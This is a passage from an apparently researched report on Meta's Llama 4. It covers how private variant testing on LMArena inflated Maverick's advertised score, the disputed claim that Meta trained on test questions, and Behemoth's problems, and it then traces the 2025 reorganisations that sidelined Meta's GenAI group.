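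Singh and colleagues identified 64 private models this way. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard, Google 10 and Amazon 7. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, bringing Meta's total to 43. They write that the 27 were tested in March, just before the release of Llama 4, but according to their own records at least two were already running in February.

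Models do not always identify themselves correctly. Some of LMArena's experimental systems called themselves ChatGPT, for example, and the researchers had to reassign them. The evidence for some variants is also thin. "Unicorn-engine-4" identified itself as Meta's only once, compared with 73 times for "kronus", but it belongs to a numbered series of seven, so it is unlikely to be another company's. The true number may also be higher, because the script captured only a small sample of contests and 14 private models never identified their maker. LMArena disputed much of the paper but did not dispute the count.

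The variants differed in style. When asked who it was, "kronus" replied "Llama, trained by Meta." "Spider" called the question refreshingly direct and then wrote several paragraphs, much like the chatty answers that visitors later saw from the experimental Maverick. Meta was evidently comparing ways of tuning its models, which is a normal use of private testing.

Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how most of the 27 variants scored. Some may have been versions of Scout or Behemoth, and others early attempts that Meta abandoned for reasons other than their scores. The records show that Meta tested many variants and advertised the score of one. It is an inference that Meta chose that variant for its score, though it is hard to think of another reason to advertise a model and not release it.

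### How much picking the best can add

Choosing the best of many scores gives a misleading result even when all the models are equally good. Suppose a developer submits 27 variants of identical quality. Their scores will still differ, because different people vote on each one and the number of votes is limited. If the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 will on average be about 2 standard deviations, or 20 points, too high. Under the formula, a 20-point lead implies a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.05)), or about 53%, against an equally good rival, when the true rate is 50%.

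A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic. If a model faces evenly matched opponents and there are no ties, the standard deviation of its score is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. That is 10 points after about 1,200 votes and 8 points after 2,000. LMArena announced the scores of models tested before release once they had 2,000 votes each, including votes from the private test.

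Singh and colleagues tested this on LMArena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere considered good enough to release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

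LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the test had found only ordinary noise. This is correct, since a 17-point gap is about what one would expect when each score is uncertain by about 20 points either way. But it does not answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting that noise.

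The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and gave two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and, elsewhere in their paper, about 50 points from testing 20. A technical critique, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulation drew random numbers from a bell curve without modelling any votes, so its result depended entirely on the width the researchers chose for the curve. The Singh paper now describes simulated contests scored with the Bradley-Terry method. The researchers may have redone the simulation after the criticism and left the old figure in one passage.

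LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table below compares the estimates. Its fourth column gives the standard deviation that would produce each gain if the scores were normally distributed.

| Estimate | Variants tested | Gain from picking the best | Standard deviation implied | Win rate against an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 50 | 11 points | 5 points | 52% |
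| Worked example | 27 | 20 points | 10 points | 53% |
| Singh and colleagues, lower figure | 20 | 50 points | 27 points | 57% |
| Singh and colleagues, higher figure | 10 | 100 points | 65 points | 64% |

Much of the disagreement is about why the variants' scores differ. LMArena estimated the effect of luck alone, among variants of equal quality. That effect fades as new visitors vote, because they have no reason to favour the variant that was lucky before. A standard deviation of 27 or 65 points is far too large to be luck after thousands of votes, so it makes sense only if visitors really like some variants more than others. LMArena argued that gains from choosing a variant that visitors really prefer are legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

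That argument works if the developer then releases the model it found. Meta released a different one, so people who downloaded Maverick did not benefit from the gain. LMArena also wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The experimental Maverick was not public, yet it appeared in second place on the leaderboard. Either LMArena did not apply its policy or it had expected Meta to release the model.

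Luck can explain only a small part of Maverick's fall. In Cohere's two tests, there was about one other model for every four points of difference. If the top of the leaderboard was similarly crowded, a fall of thirty places would mean a drop of more than 100 points, of which luck might account for 20. Most of the rest must have come from the tuning, which fits Zuckerberg's comments about how easy the tuning was.

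Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggests how tuning could have this effect. They trained three copies of a small model, identical except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data came from LMArena contests. They compared the copies with a small Llama 3.1 model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The win rate rose with the share of LMArena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra training had made their answers more appealing to LMArena's visitors without making them more knowledgeable. LMArena objected that the experiment did not measure human votes, because another AI model had judged the Arena-Hard answers. The experiment also does not show what data Meta used.

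The researchers accused LMArena of giving a few large companies privileges that others did not know about. LMArena denied this, writing that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena's systems could handle, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Under that rule, LMArena would have marked Meta's score as provisional, but Meta could still have advertised it.

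Singh and colleagues later presented *The Leaderboard Illusion* at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The abstract on the conference's website still reports the 27 variants, but attributes them to "one provider" without naming Meta.

### The claim that Meta trained on test questions

The most serious accusation came from someone who claimed to have worked on Llama 4. The day after the release, this person posted on a Chinese website that the model was still far behind the best open models after repeated training. According to the translation Neowin quotes, company leaders had then "suggested mixing various benchmark test sets into the post-training process" to make the results look acceptable. The writer claimed to have resigned over this and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report.

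Training a model on test questions is worse than submitting a tuned model. A tuned model does give the answers that people vote for, but one trained on the questions may be repeating memorised answers, so its score no longer measures ability.

There are several reasons to doubt the post. Nobody has confirmed who wrote it. The writer says leaders suggested the practice, but only implies that the team carried it out. The post also mentions a deadline at the end of April, which is odd because the model had already come out on April 5. The writer had also "heard" that Meta's vice president of AI resigned for the same reason. This presumably means Joelle Pineau, whose departure was already public, but she ran FAIR, which did not build Llama 4.

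Al-Dahle denied the accusation on X within two days of the release. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that the rumours concerned both Maverick and Scout. Al-Dahle said users had noticed uneven quality because the companies hosting the models had received them as soon as they were ready and needed several days to set them up properly. This could explain why the released Maverick worked better on some services than on others, but not the difference between LMArena and everywhere else, because LMArena was running a different model.

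The independent tests do not settle whether Maverick had memorised benchmark questions. A model that has memorised a benchmark should do well on it and worse on unfamiliar questions of the same kind, and Vals AI's results fit that pattern a little. But tax and contract law require different knowledge from science questions, and developers often prepare their models for well-known benchmarks without using the actual questions. Maverick also came last on MedQA, which does not fit the pattern because its questions come from published medical exams, although Vals AI lists it with the private tests. Epoch AI's check does not help, since a model that had memorised the GPQA questions would have done just as well when Epoch AI asked them.

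The only source for the accusation is one anonymous post, and LeCun did not repeat the claim. The executive who denied it was the one with the most to lose if it were true.

### Did Meta use different models for different benchmarks?

LeCun was right in the narrowest sense, because Meta launched Maverick with results from at least two models, the experimental version on LMArena and another on the standard benchmarks. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey with almost the same title as Meta's announcement, treats the LMArena score of 1417 as a marketing claim, separate from the benchmark results Meta published with the model.

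The public evidence is weak for the broader reading of LeCun's words, that the team picked the best variant for each test. Epoch AI tested the released Maverick on GPQA Diamond, and its result supported Meta's figure. Maverick also ranked high in Vals AI's rankings for GPQA Diamond and MMLU Pro, which suggests that Meta did not need a special model to do well on those tests. The press report in Briefly also named Scout, but no second version of it, like the experimental Maverick, seems to have become publicly known.

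The broader claim could still be true. Epoch AI checked only one benchmark, and a variant that scored two or three points higher than the released model would have passed. Meta's figures for long documents came from its own internal runs. Small gains on several tests would fit LeCun's phrase "a little bit" better than the LMArena result does, where the difference was thirty places. Only someone who had seen Meta's internal results could say whether this happened.

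The actions outsiders have confirmed would not have needed many people. A small team could have tuned a chat version of Maverick and submitted it, and whoever approved the announcement decided to include its score.

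## What Meta insiders told reporters in 2025

In 2025, months before LeCun's interview, people inside Meta mostly told reporters that Zuckerberg had lost confidence because Llama 4 was weaker than Meta had hoped, its largest version was late, and competitors were ahead. Losing confidence in a whole organisation over the LMArena score would be strange if only a few people handled it, but two people also told the New York Times that the benchmarks had upset him.

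### Trouble before the release

Meta was worried about Llama 4 before outsiders could test it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it presented as equal to ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that Meta set up four "war rooms" in response. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might outperform even the next Llama.

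On 4 April, the day before Llama 4's release, The Information reported that Meta had pushed back the date at least twice. Its two sources said one reason was that the model had done worse than Meta hoped on reasoning and mathematics, according to TheFly's *Meta could push back release of Llama 4 model again*. Jaiswal (2025), in *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*, adds that Meta worried the model was worse than OpenAI's models at humanlike voice conversation.

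The Information's sources expected the release at the end of April, which makes the end-of-April deadline in the anonymous post about test questions less odd. The matching date doesn't show that the writer worked at Meta, because it was already public two days before the post appeared.

The design of the model had also changed. Meta had argued for more than a year about whether to use a mixture of experts, and DeepSeek's success with that design was a turning point, according to The Decoder's *Meta reportedly prepares to launch Llama 4 after delays and internal overhaul*. CNBC's sources, whom Siegler quotes in *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, gave a similar account in July. They traced Llama 4's struggles to January, when DeepSeek's R1 caught Meta off guard and executives thought they saw a way to leapfrog OpenAI. Some of GenAI's staff wanted to keep the "dense" design of earlier Llamas, which uses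 every parameter on every piece of text. If Meta only settled the argument in January, GenAI had about three months until the release, very little time for models of this size.

In late 2024, Zuckerberg began emailing AI researchers outside Meta to ask whether they would like to join, according to two people cited in *In pursuit of Godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*, a New York Times article by Isaac and Metz published on 27 June 2025.

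### Who was frustrated, and about what

On 15 May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that senior executives were frustrated with the team that built Llama 4 and blamed it for the lack of progress on Behemoth. As a result, they were considering significant management changes in the AI product group (Dow Jones, *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*, 2025). The Journal attributed this to "people familiar with their views", who may have heard the complaints second-hand, and did not say whether Zuckerberg was one of the executives. It mentioned the LMArena episode but did not connect it to the executives' frustration.

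In the second week of June, Bloomberg reported that Zuckerberg was "frustrated with Meta Platforms Inc.'s shortfalls in AI", in opening lines that appear in OODA Loop's *Zuckerberg Is Personally Recruiting New 'Superintelligence' AI Team at Meta*. He was interviewing most of the candidates for a new group of about 50 people himself, some of them at his homes, and had rearranged the office so that the group would sit near him. The Decoder's *Zuckerberg forms elite AI team to catch up with competitors* summarises the story and links the new team to his dissatisfaction with Llama 4, which people inside Meta had called overambitious and underperforming. It also lists the LMArena variant and Behemoth's delay among the setbacks behind the decision.

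In CNBC's *A frustrated Zuckerberg makes his biggest AI bet* (10 June 2025), current and former employees said Zuckerberg had grown agitated because companies like OpenAI seemed to be ahead in both models and consumer apps. Developers' poor opinion of Llama 4 then frustrated him further. CNBC did not say exactly when the agitation began, but "further" implies that it was before April. The article does not mention the LMArena score.

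When Meta split GenAI in May, it made Ahmad Al-Dahle, the group's head, co-leader of one half. According to CNBC's sources, people at the company took this as "a sign that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in him". LeCun used almost the same words more than six months later, but about the whole GenAI team. Al-Dahle's colleagues were interpreting a reorganisation, and none of them reported hearing Zuckerberg say he had lost confidence.

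The New York Times also reported that month, according to Quartz's summary, that failing releases such as Llama 4 had frustrated Zuckerberg. Isaac and Metz's longer article on 27 June is the only one of these reports to connect his feelings directly to the benchmarks. People with knowledge of the matter told them that Zuckerberg learned after the release that his team had wanted the models to look good even though they were doing worse than hoped. Two people said that he "was not briefed on the customized tests and was upset".

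"Customized tests" is a strange description of what happened on LMArena, where Meta customised the model, not the test. The reporters may have been imprecise, or the two people may have meant something broader, such as choosing a different model for each test, which LeCun later alleged.

| Date in 2025 | Report | Sources | Whose frustration | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | Wall Street Journal, in Dow Jones' text | People familiar with executives' views | Senior executives | The Llama 4 team's performance; Behemoth |
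| Second week of June | Bloomberg, in The Decoder's summary | People familiar with Zuckerberg's plans | Zuckerberg | Llama 4's weakness; Behemoth; the LMArena variant |
| 10 June | CNBC | Current and former employees | Zuckerberg | Competitors' lead, then Llama 4's reception |
| June | New York Times, in Quartz's summary | Unnamed | Zuckerberg | Failing releases such as Llama 4 |
| 27 June | Isaac and Metz | People close to Zuckerberg; two people on the benchmarks | Zuckerberg | Falling behind; tests he had not known about |

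According to CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (9 December 2025), chief product officer Chris Cox no longer oversaw GenAI after the "botched release" of Llama 4. If Cox lost responsibility for the group because of the release, the consequences reached well above the people who tuned the model for LMArena.

### How much the reports confirm one another

Much of the extensive coverage repeated the same few stories. RetailWire's *Mark Zuckerberg, 'Frustrated' by Llama 4, Assembles Meta 'Superintelligence' Team* (2025) cites CNN, which cited the Times and Bloomberg. Nusca's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) takes its sentence about frustrated executives from the Journal. The language also grew stronger as the story spread. Wilkins's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Reportedly Absolutely Furious at His Own Failure* relies on CNBC and Bloomberg, but CNBC's word was "agitated".

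Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg's supersized AI ambitions* (2025) cited its own source, who confirmed that Meta wanted to recruit 50 top researchers. Axios also described Zuckerberg as "steaming" but did not attribute that to the source.

Only the Journal, Bloomberg, CNBC and the Times seem to have spoken to people about the frustration itself. None of them named its sources, so they could have spoken to some of the same people. Readers also cannot tell whether LeCun was one of the two people who told the Times about the benchmarks, or whether he heard the story from one of them, so his interview may add less to the Times' account than it seems to.

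The sources knew a lot about Meta's plans. The Journal reported that Meta was considering management changes, and Meta split GenAI later that month. In June, reporters described the investment in Scale AI and Alexandr Wang's new job before Meta announced either, so some of the sources were probably close to Zuckerberg or to people who worked with him.

The insiders were probably less reliable about Zuckerberg's motives. Someone in a meeting can report that he was angry but may have to guess which problem angered him most. Some may also have wanted to shift the blame. An executive who had supervised or promoted Llama 4 would rather blame the team than the schedule, while a former employee might prefer to blame the managers. Still, people with different interests told four newsrooms much the same thing, so it is hard to doubt that Zuckerberg was frustrated by June.

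### What happened to Behemoth

Meta originally planned to release Behemoth in April 2025, in time for its first AI conference for developers. It announced the model that month and published results from an early version. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, this version beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several benchmarks but trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

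In late April Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Behemoth would be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier". It was so big that Meta had to build new infrastructure just for the last stage of training, and he was still working out how an ordinary developer might use it.

By then the release was slipping. The Journal reported that Meta moved its internal target to June and then to the autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve the model much, and some staff doubted that it was enough of an advance on earlier versions to justify a release. They also worried that it would not live up to Meta's earlier public claims. CNBC's sources said that Zuckerberg was holding the model back because he worried about how it compared with competitors' models.

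According to TechCrunch's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, which cites the New York Times, Meta had finished training Behemoth by July, but the model's internal results were disappointing and testing stopped when the new superintelligence lab started work. Siegler quotes a Times passage in which two people said that Wang and a few other top members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company still planned to release leading open models but had never released everything it developed.

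On 19 August the Times reported that Wang's team had abandoned Behemoth and was building a new model from scratch, according to Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* and Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025). Newcomers often prefer to start over, so the team's decision is weaker evidence against Behemoth than the doubts of the people who had built it.

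The most detailed explanation of what went wrong comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, blame two design choices, the training data and poor management. (Dylan Patel, the first author, is not the podcaster.)

The first design choice concerned attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to those before it. A text of n tokens has about n²/2 pairs to compare, so doubling its length quadruples the work. Meta used "chunked" attention, which divides the text into blocks of c tokens and compares only tokens in the same block, leaving about nc/2 pairs. For example, 256,000 tokens in blocks of 8,000 take 1/32 of the work. But the first token in each block is not compared with any earlier token. Some of Behemoth's layers still compared tokens across the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think this was not enough.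 They believe chunking made it harder for the model to reason over long stretches of text, and that Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem.

The second choice was about how to divide work among the experts, the sub-networks in a mixture of experts. Usually a router sends each token to the K experts that suit it best, but some experts then get far more work than others. With "expert choice" routing, each expert instead takes the N tokens that suit it best, where

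N = K × T / E

T is the number of tokens processed together and E is the number of experts. With 128,000 tokens in a training step, 16 experts and a K of 1, each expert takes 8,000 tokens. This spreads the work evenly in training but does not suit a model writing an answer, because it produces only one token at a time per answer. If it is writing 16 answers at once, each expert gets a single token. In training, an expert can also compare a token with later ones in the same text, which do not exist yet when the model is writing.

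Meta switched to the usual method partway through training. Patel and colleagues say such switches are not unusual, but that this one left Behemoth meaningfully worse than a model trained with that method from the start.

During training, Meta also switched from public collections of web pages to pages gathered by its own crawler, which it had trouble cleaning and deduplicating. GenAI had competing research directions and nobody to choose between them. Some design choices went into the model without proper ablations, which are trial runs with and without a change to measure its effect.

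SemiAnalysis presented these causes as its belief and cited no sources for them, so they are less certain than the delays. But they suggest a connection between Behemoth's problems and those of the released models, because Meta trained Scout and Maverick partly on Behemoth's outputs, a method called distillation. Patel and colleagues think this bypassed some of Behemoth's flaws but that Behemoth still limited the smaller models. If so, the executives' complaints about Llama 4 and about Behemoth were partly about the same failure.

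### What Zuckerberg said about starting again

Zuckerberg has explained several times why he built a new lab. In a July 2025 interview with The Information, he said that developing superintelligence did not take a massive team. He wanted "the smallest group of people who can fit the whole thing in their head" (quoted in Siegler). In September, when TBD Lab had about 50 members, he compared it to a boat that needs effort from everyone on board. He said that anyone not "pulling their weight" does far more harm there than in many other parts of Meta (Fortune, 2025).

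That month Zuckerberg also told the journalist Alex Heath that he "didn't feel like we were on the trajectory" to be at the frontier. He had therefore decided to "take a step back and build a new lab", according to Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. In a later interview, he said of Llama 4, "When we launched that, I think we were off the trajectory". The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'* reports that he also admitted he had wrongly assumed that scaling up language models would be like Meta's other machine-learning work.

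Zuckerberg doesn't mention the benchmarks in any of these remarks. They may still have mattered to him, because a chief executive has little to gain from telling the public that his staff misled him. But his explanation adds a possible cause that the insiders mostly leave out. If he had decided that large teams were the wrong way to build these models, he would have moved the work away from GenAI even if he trusted everyone in it. Meta's AI division had grown from a few hundred people in 2023 to more than 1,000 by 2025, and Isaac and Metz report that the growth led to infighting.

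### Benchmarks, performance or both

LeCun mentioned Zuckerberg's loss of confidence right after discussing the benchmarks, and the two people who spoke to the Times support that connection. It would also explain why Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people and not just the model, since a chief executive can work with a team that admits its model is weak but can't plan around results he doesn't trust. Zuckerberg had also publicly promised that the model would be a "beast" and promoted its release in an Instagram video, so the accusations embarrassed him personally.

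Zuckerberg's response fits weak performance better than dishonesty as the reason he lost confidence in the team. He offered researchers enormous sums to join a new lab, which is a way to get better models. If dishonesty had been his main concern, he would more likely have dismissed whoever approved the LMArena score. Instead, Al-Dahle, who had defended the release, stayed on as co-leader of AGI Foundations, which took over Llama. The executives in the Journal's story wanted to change the management because of Behemoth. Zuckerberg also seemed relaxed when he discussed the tuned version of Maverick in late April, which makes it less likely that the benchmarks were the main cause.

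Some of Zuckerberg's frustration clearly predated the release, since he first emailed outside researchers in late 2024 and the war rooms date from January. But he seems to have been unhappy with Meta's position rather than with GenAI, which CNBC reported he still favoured over FAIR. He changed his mind about the group between the release in early April and the split in May. The poor reception, the LMArena episode and Behemoth's delay all fell within those weeks, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered most.

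By Isaac and Metz's account, the team wanted Llama 4 to look good because it was doing worse than hoped. Zuckerberg would then have learned about the weakness and the attempt to hide it at about the same time. In June, Fortune (2025) listed the complaints about Llama 4: a rushed release, a lack of transparency, possibly inflated results and a failure to keep up with DeepSeek.

Zuckerberg most likely lost confidence in GenAI because of both the models' performance and the way their benchmark results were handled, with performance mattering more. He would probably have reorganised the team even if there had been no problem with the benchmark results, because Llama 4 was behind and Behemoth was stuck. The LMArena score probably wouldn't have led him to do so if the models had been as good as he hoped, though finding out about it late may well have made him less willing to give the same managers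 another chance.

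## What the reorganisations did to the GenAI group

GenAI's managers got another chance, but it lasted about twelve weeks. Meta split GenAI in two in May 2025, put both halves into a new division under Alexandr Wang in June, and in August dissolved the half responsible for Llama. By the end of August, Wang's own team, TBD Lab, was building Meta's next models.

Zuckerberg therefore sidelined GenAI in the sense that he gave its main job to someone else. LeCun's phrase "the entire GenAI organization" is less accurate when applied to its people, because some of them kept important work. TBD Lab also built its first model partly with code and data from Llama 4.

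### May 2025: two smaller groups

On 27 May Chris Cox, the chief product officer, sent staff a memo dividing the organisation. Connor Hayes would lead an AI products team, responsible for the Meta AI assistant, AI Studio (a tool for making custom chatbots) and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Ahmad Al-Dahle, until then the head of GenAI, and Amir Frenkel would jointly run AGI Foundations, responsible for the Llama models and work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. According to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, no executives were leaving and Meta was not cutting jobs.

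Cox wrote that he wanted to "give each org more ownership" and make teams less dependent on one another. This is believable, since one job can easily delay the other when the same group trains models and ships features. Axios adds that Meta hoped smaller teams would develop products faster. But Meta had reshuffled its AI teams for much the same reason in 2023, the year it created GenAI, so it evidently thought the old structure had become too slow.

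In late May, the people who had made Llama 4 were still responsible for Llama. Al-Dahle now shared the leadership of half of his former organisation, which looks like a demotion. But his unit also gained a multimedia team from FAIR, and it would have been odd to give that team to a unit Zuckerberg had already given up on.

The memo shows that Cox was still reorganising the GenAI group more than seven weeks after the release of Llama 4. CNBC later reported that he no longer oversaw GenAI after the "botched release", but he did not lose that responsibility immediately.

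### June 2025: an outsider takes over

On 12 June Meta announced that it would pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, Wang's data-labelling company, valuing Scale at just over $29 billion. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Wang joined Meta with a small group of Scale's employees and stayed on Scale's board. Meta's stake carries no votes, according to Fortune, so the investment gave Meta a new AI chief and a supplier's goodwill but no formal control of Scale.

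Zuckerberg considered others before Wang. *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI* (Zeff and Temkin, 2025) says he reportedly held talks with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and tried to buy the start-ups of former OpenAI executives Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, but all three turned him down.

Everyone on that list worked outside Meta, which reveals more about GenAI than the choice of Wang does. Al-Dahle's group had built Llama 3, which came close to the best models at the time, while Wang had never run a research lab. But Zuckerberg had other reasons to want Wang. According to the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge*, published a year later, he believed that Wang's contacts and intensity could help rebuild Meta's research organisation. Still, he could have hired Wang to recruit people and left Al-Dahle in charge of the models.

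Zuckerberg announced the new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), in a memo on 30 June. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) reports that, according to the memo, the division combined FAIR, AGI Foundations and the AI products team with a new lab for "developing the next generation of our models". Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, took charge of AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg also named 11 researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

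The phrase about the next generation of models is the best evidence for LeCun's claim. AGI Foundations still had Llama, including the unfinished Behemoth, but its staff now looked after the current models while other people prepared to build the next ones. Zuckerberg made that decision less than three months after Llama 4 came out and five weeks after Cox's memo.

### August 2025: four teams

In August Wang divided the new division again. Field (2025), in *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, quotes his memo, which set out four teams:

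- TBD Lab (for "to be determined"), under Wang himself, would train the largest models.
- FAIR, under Rob Fergus, would continue its research and pass more of it to TBD Lab.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, would take in the teams working on the assistant, voice, media and tools for developers, among others.
- MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani, a longtime engineering executive at Meta, would look after chips, data and software tools.

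AGI Foundations had no place in this structure. Wang wrote that Meta would dissolve it and move its employees into the four teams. Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*, which follows a Bloomberg story, reports that this step involved no layoffs. Chang and Wang, in *Meta restructures AI lab into four units, eyes potential job cuts*, describe TBD Lab as the team for large language models like Llama. (The second author is Sherri Wang, a journalist.)

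| From | Who had the Llama work | Who led it | Whom they reported to |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | GenAI | Al-Dahle | Cox |
| 27 May 2025 | AGI Foundations | Al-Dahle and Frenkel | Probably Cox |
| 30 June 2025 | AGI Foundations, but a new lab had the next generation | Al-Dahle and Frenkel; Wang over the whole division | Probably Wang; Wang to Zuckerberg |
| August 2025 | TBD Lab | Wang | Zuckerberg |

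Two of the reporting lines are inferences, one from the fact that Cox wrote the May memo and the other from Wang's position as head of MSL. The rest come from the memos and press reports about them.

Wang, like Cox before him, gave speed as his reason. He told employees that the new structure would let them "reach superintelligence with more velocity over the long term", according to an email that Business Insider published and that *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) cites. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called the changes "mundane" and said Meta was simply setting up a structure after bringing in new people.

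That may be a fair description of the August reorganisation, but that reorganisation only completed what Zuckerberg had begun in June. A company that just wants to move faster can merge teams, split them or hire more engineers, as Cox tried to do in May. It doesn't need to bring in a chief from outside and put him in charge of the next model.

Mike Proulx, an analyst at Forrester, told Goldman that the upheaval did not worry him, because a field moving this fast involves many changes of direction. Meta's own staff seem to have been less relaxed. In *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*, Murphy, Criddle and Hammond (2025) count this as the fourth overhaul of Meta's AI efforts in six months and quote a joke by a Meta research scientist: "One more reorg and everything will be fixed".

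### Who lost standing

Al-Dahle led all of GenAI until May 2025, then half of it with a co-leader, and in August Wang did not name him head of any team. Capital Brief, citing Bloomberg, reported that he and Frenkel would work on strategic initiatives within MSL and report to Wang, the chief AI officer. Despite this senior reporting line, Al-Dahle had lost the staff and models that had made him important.

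Cox remained chief product officer but lost oversight of generative AI, because Wang reported directly to Zuckerberg. Meta told Murphy and colleagues that Cox "remains heavily involved" in its wider AI efforts, including the recommendation systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Cox therefore still had charge of some very valuable AI. Meta's statement is consistent with the report, since recommendation is a different kind of AI from chatbots.

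Hayes, who had led the products half since May, left to run Threads, Meta's rival to X, before Wang announced the August structure. The move took him out of the AI groups, though it was not obviously a demotion. So within three months, none of the three leaders Cox had appointed still led the team he had given them.

Murphy and colleagues wrote that the shake-up had "partially sidelined" Meta's older leaders. They gave Al-Dahle and Cox as examples, and also LeCun, because he now reported to Wang. Four months later, in the same newspaper, LeCun said GenAI had been "sidelined". "Partially sidelined" fits better, at least for the executives, who all still had jobs at Meta that August.

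There is less evidence about ordinary staff. Zeff and Temkin report that Meta's previous GenAI team had "seen its scope limited", citing two former employees and one current member of MSL. They do not say which work the team had lost or whether any of the three sources had belonged to it. But the claim is very likely true, given the sizes of the groups involved. TBD Lab had about 50 members in September, while Meta's AI division had passed 1,000 people before the hiring spree. Even if everyone in the lab had come from the old division, at least 19 out of 20 people in that division would not have joined the lab. The true share was higher, because Zuckerberg had filled the lab largely with recruits from other companies.

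People outside the lab also had fewer chips to work with. Meta told Murphy and colleagues that it believed TBD Lab had "the greatest compute-per-researcher in the industry". Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a Llama engineer without that allocation could not have built a competing model. The lab also worked in a secure part of Meta's headquarters that required special badges, and the Financial Times reports that staff from other teams had occasionally been caught trying to sneak in. Wang and Zuckerberg both had offices inside.

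Pay made the difference in status hard to ignore. Chang and Wang report that longtime employees resented the nine-figure packages Meta was offering newcomers.

Still, being left out of TBD Lab was not a judgement on GenAI alone. Ruben Mayer, a senior executive who came from Scale with Wang, oversaw data operations and reported to Wang but never joined the lab. A current MSL employee told Zeff and Temkin that several other Scale executives were also outside it. If Wang kept out people he had brought with him, he presumably wanted a small team with a particular kind of research skill. On a podcast in 2026, he argued that a very small team of exceptional people will always move faster than a large organisation where many people share responsibility.

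### Who kept important work

Reports differ on what happened to Frenkel. Capital Brief and Chang and Wang say he moved to strategic projects with Al-Dahle, while Built In lists him with Ramani as a leader of MSL Infra. These could both be true if "strategic initiatives" was a placeholder and the work turned out to be infrastructure. Murphy and colleagues describe only Al-Dahle as having no team, which fits this reading. If Built In is right, one of the two people in charge of Llama in June was helping to run Meta's AI computing by late August, which would be a strange job for someone Zuckerberg no longer trusted.

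Many product staff probably saw less change than the executives did. Friedman's team took in the groups working on the assistant, voice and media, whose employees got a new boss and a new team name. Their work still mattered, since Meta says more than a billion people use its AI products each month. An engineer who was improving the assistant's voice in April and still doing so in September would have had little reason to feel sidelined.

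The people hit hardest were those who had trained the Llama models and did not get into TBD Lab. Some of them could join under Wang's memo, which listed the lab as one of four teams that would receive staff from AGI Foundations. The number who joined is not public, but it would be the best single test of whether LeCun was right to say "entire".

LeCun's description of the group as "sidelined" is accurate for the organisation, which had lost its name, its head and its main task by the end of August, but too sweeping for its staff. Zuckerberg clearly gave the next models to someone else and reduced the authority of Al-Dahle and Cox. Some staff must have moved to less important work, though probably not most of those who built products. Meta did not dismiss the group in any of the three reorganisations.

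The structures alone do not show why Zuckerberg reorganised the group. He has said that he wanted a team small enough for its members to hold the whole project in their heads, and a lab of 50 would have excluded most of GenAI even if he had admired everyone in it. That explains the lab's size better than its leadership, since a small group drawn from the Llama team, under Al-Dahle, would also have met the requirement.

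### FAIR lost ground as well

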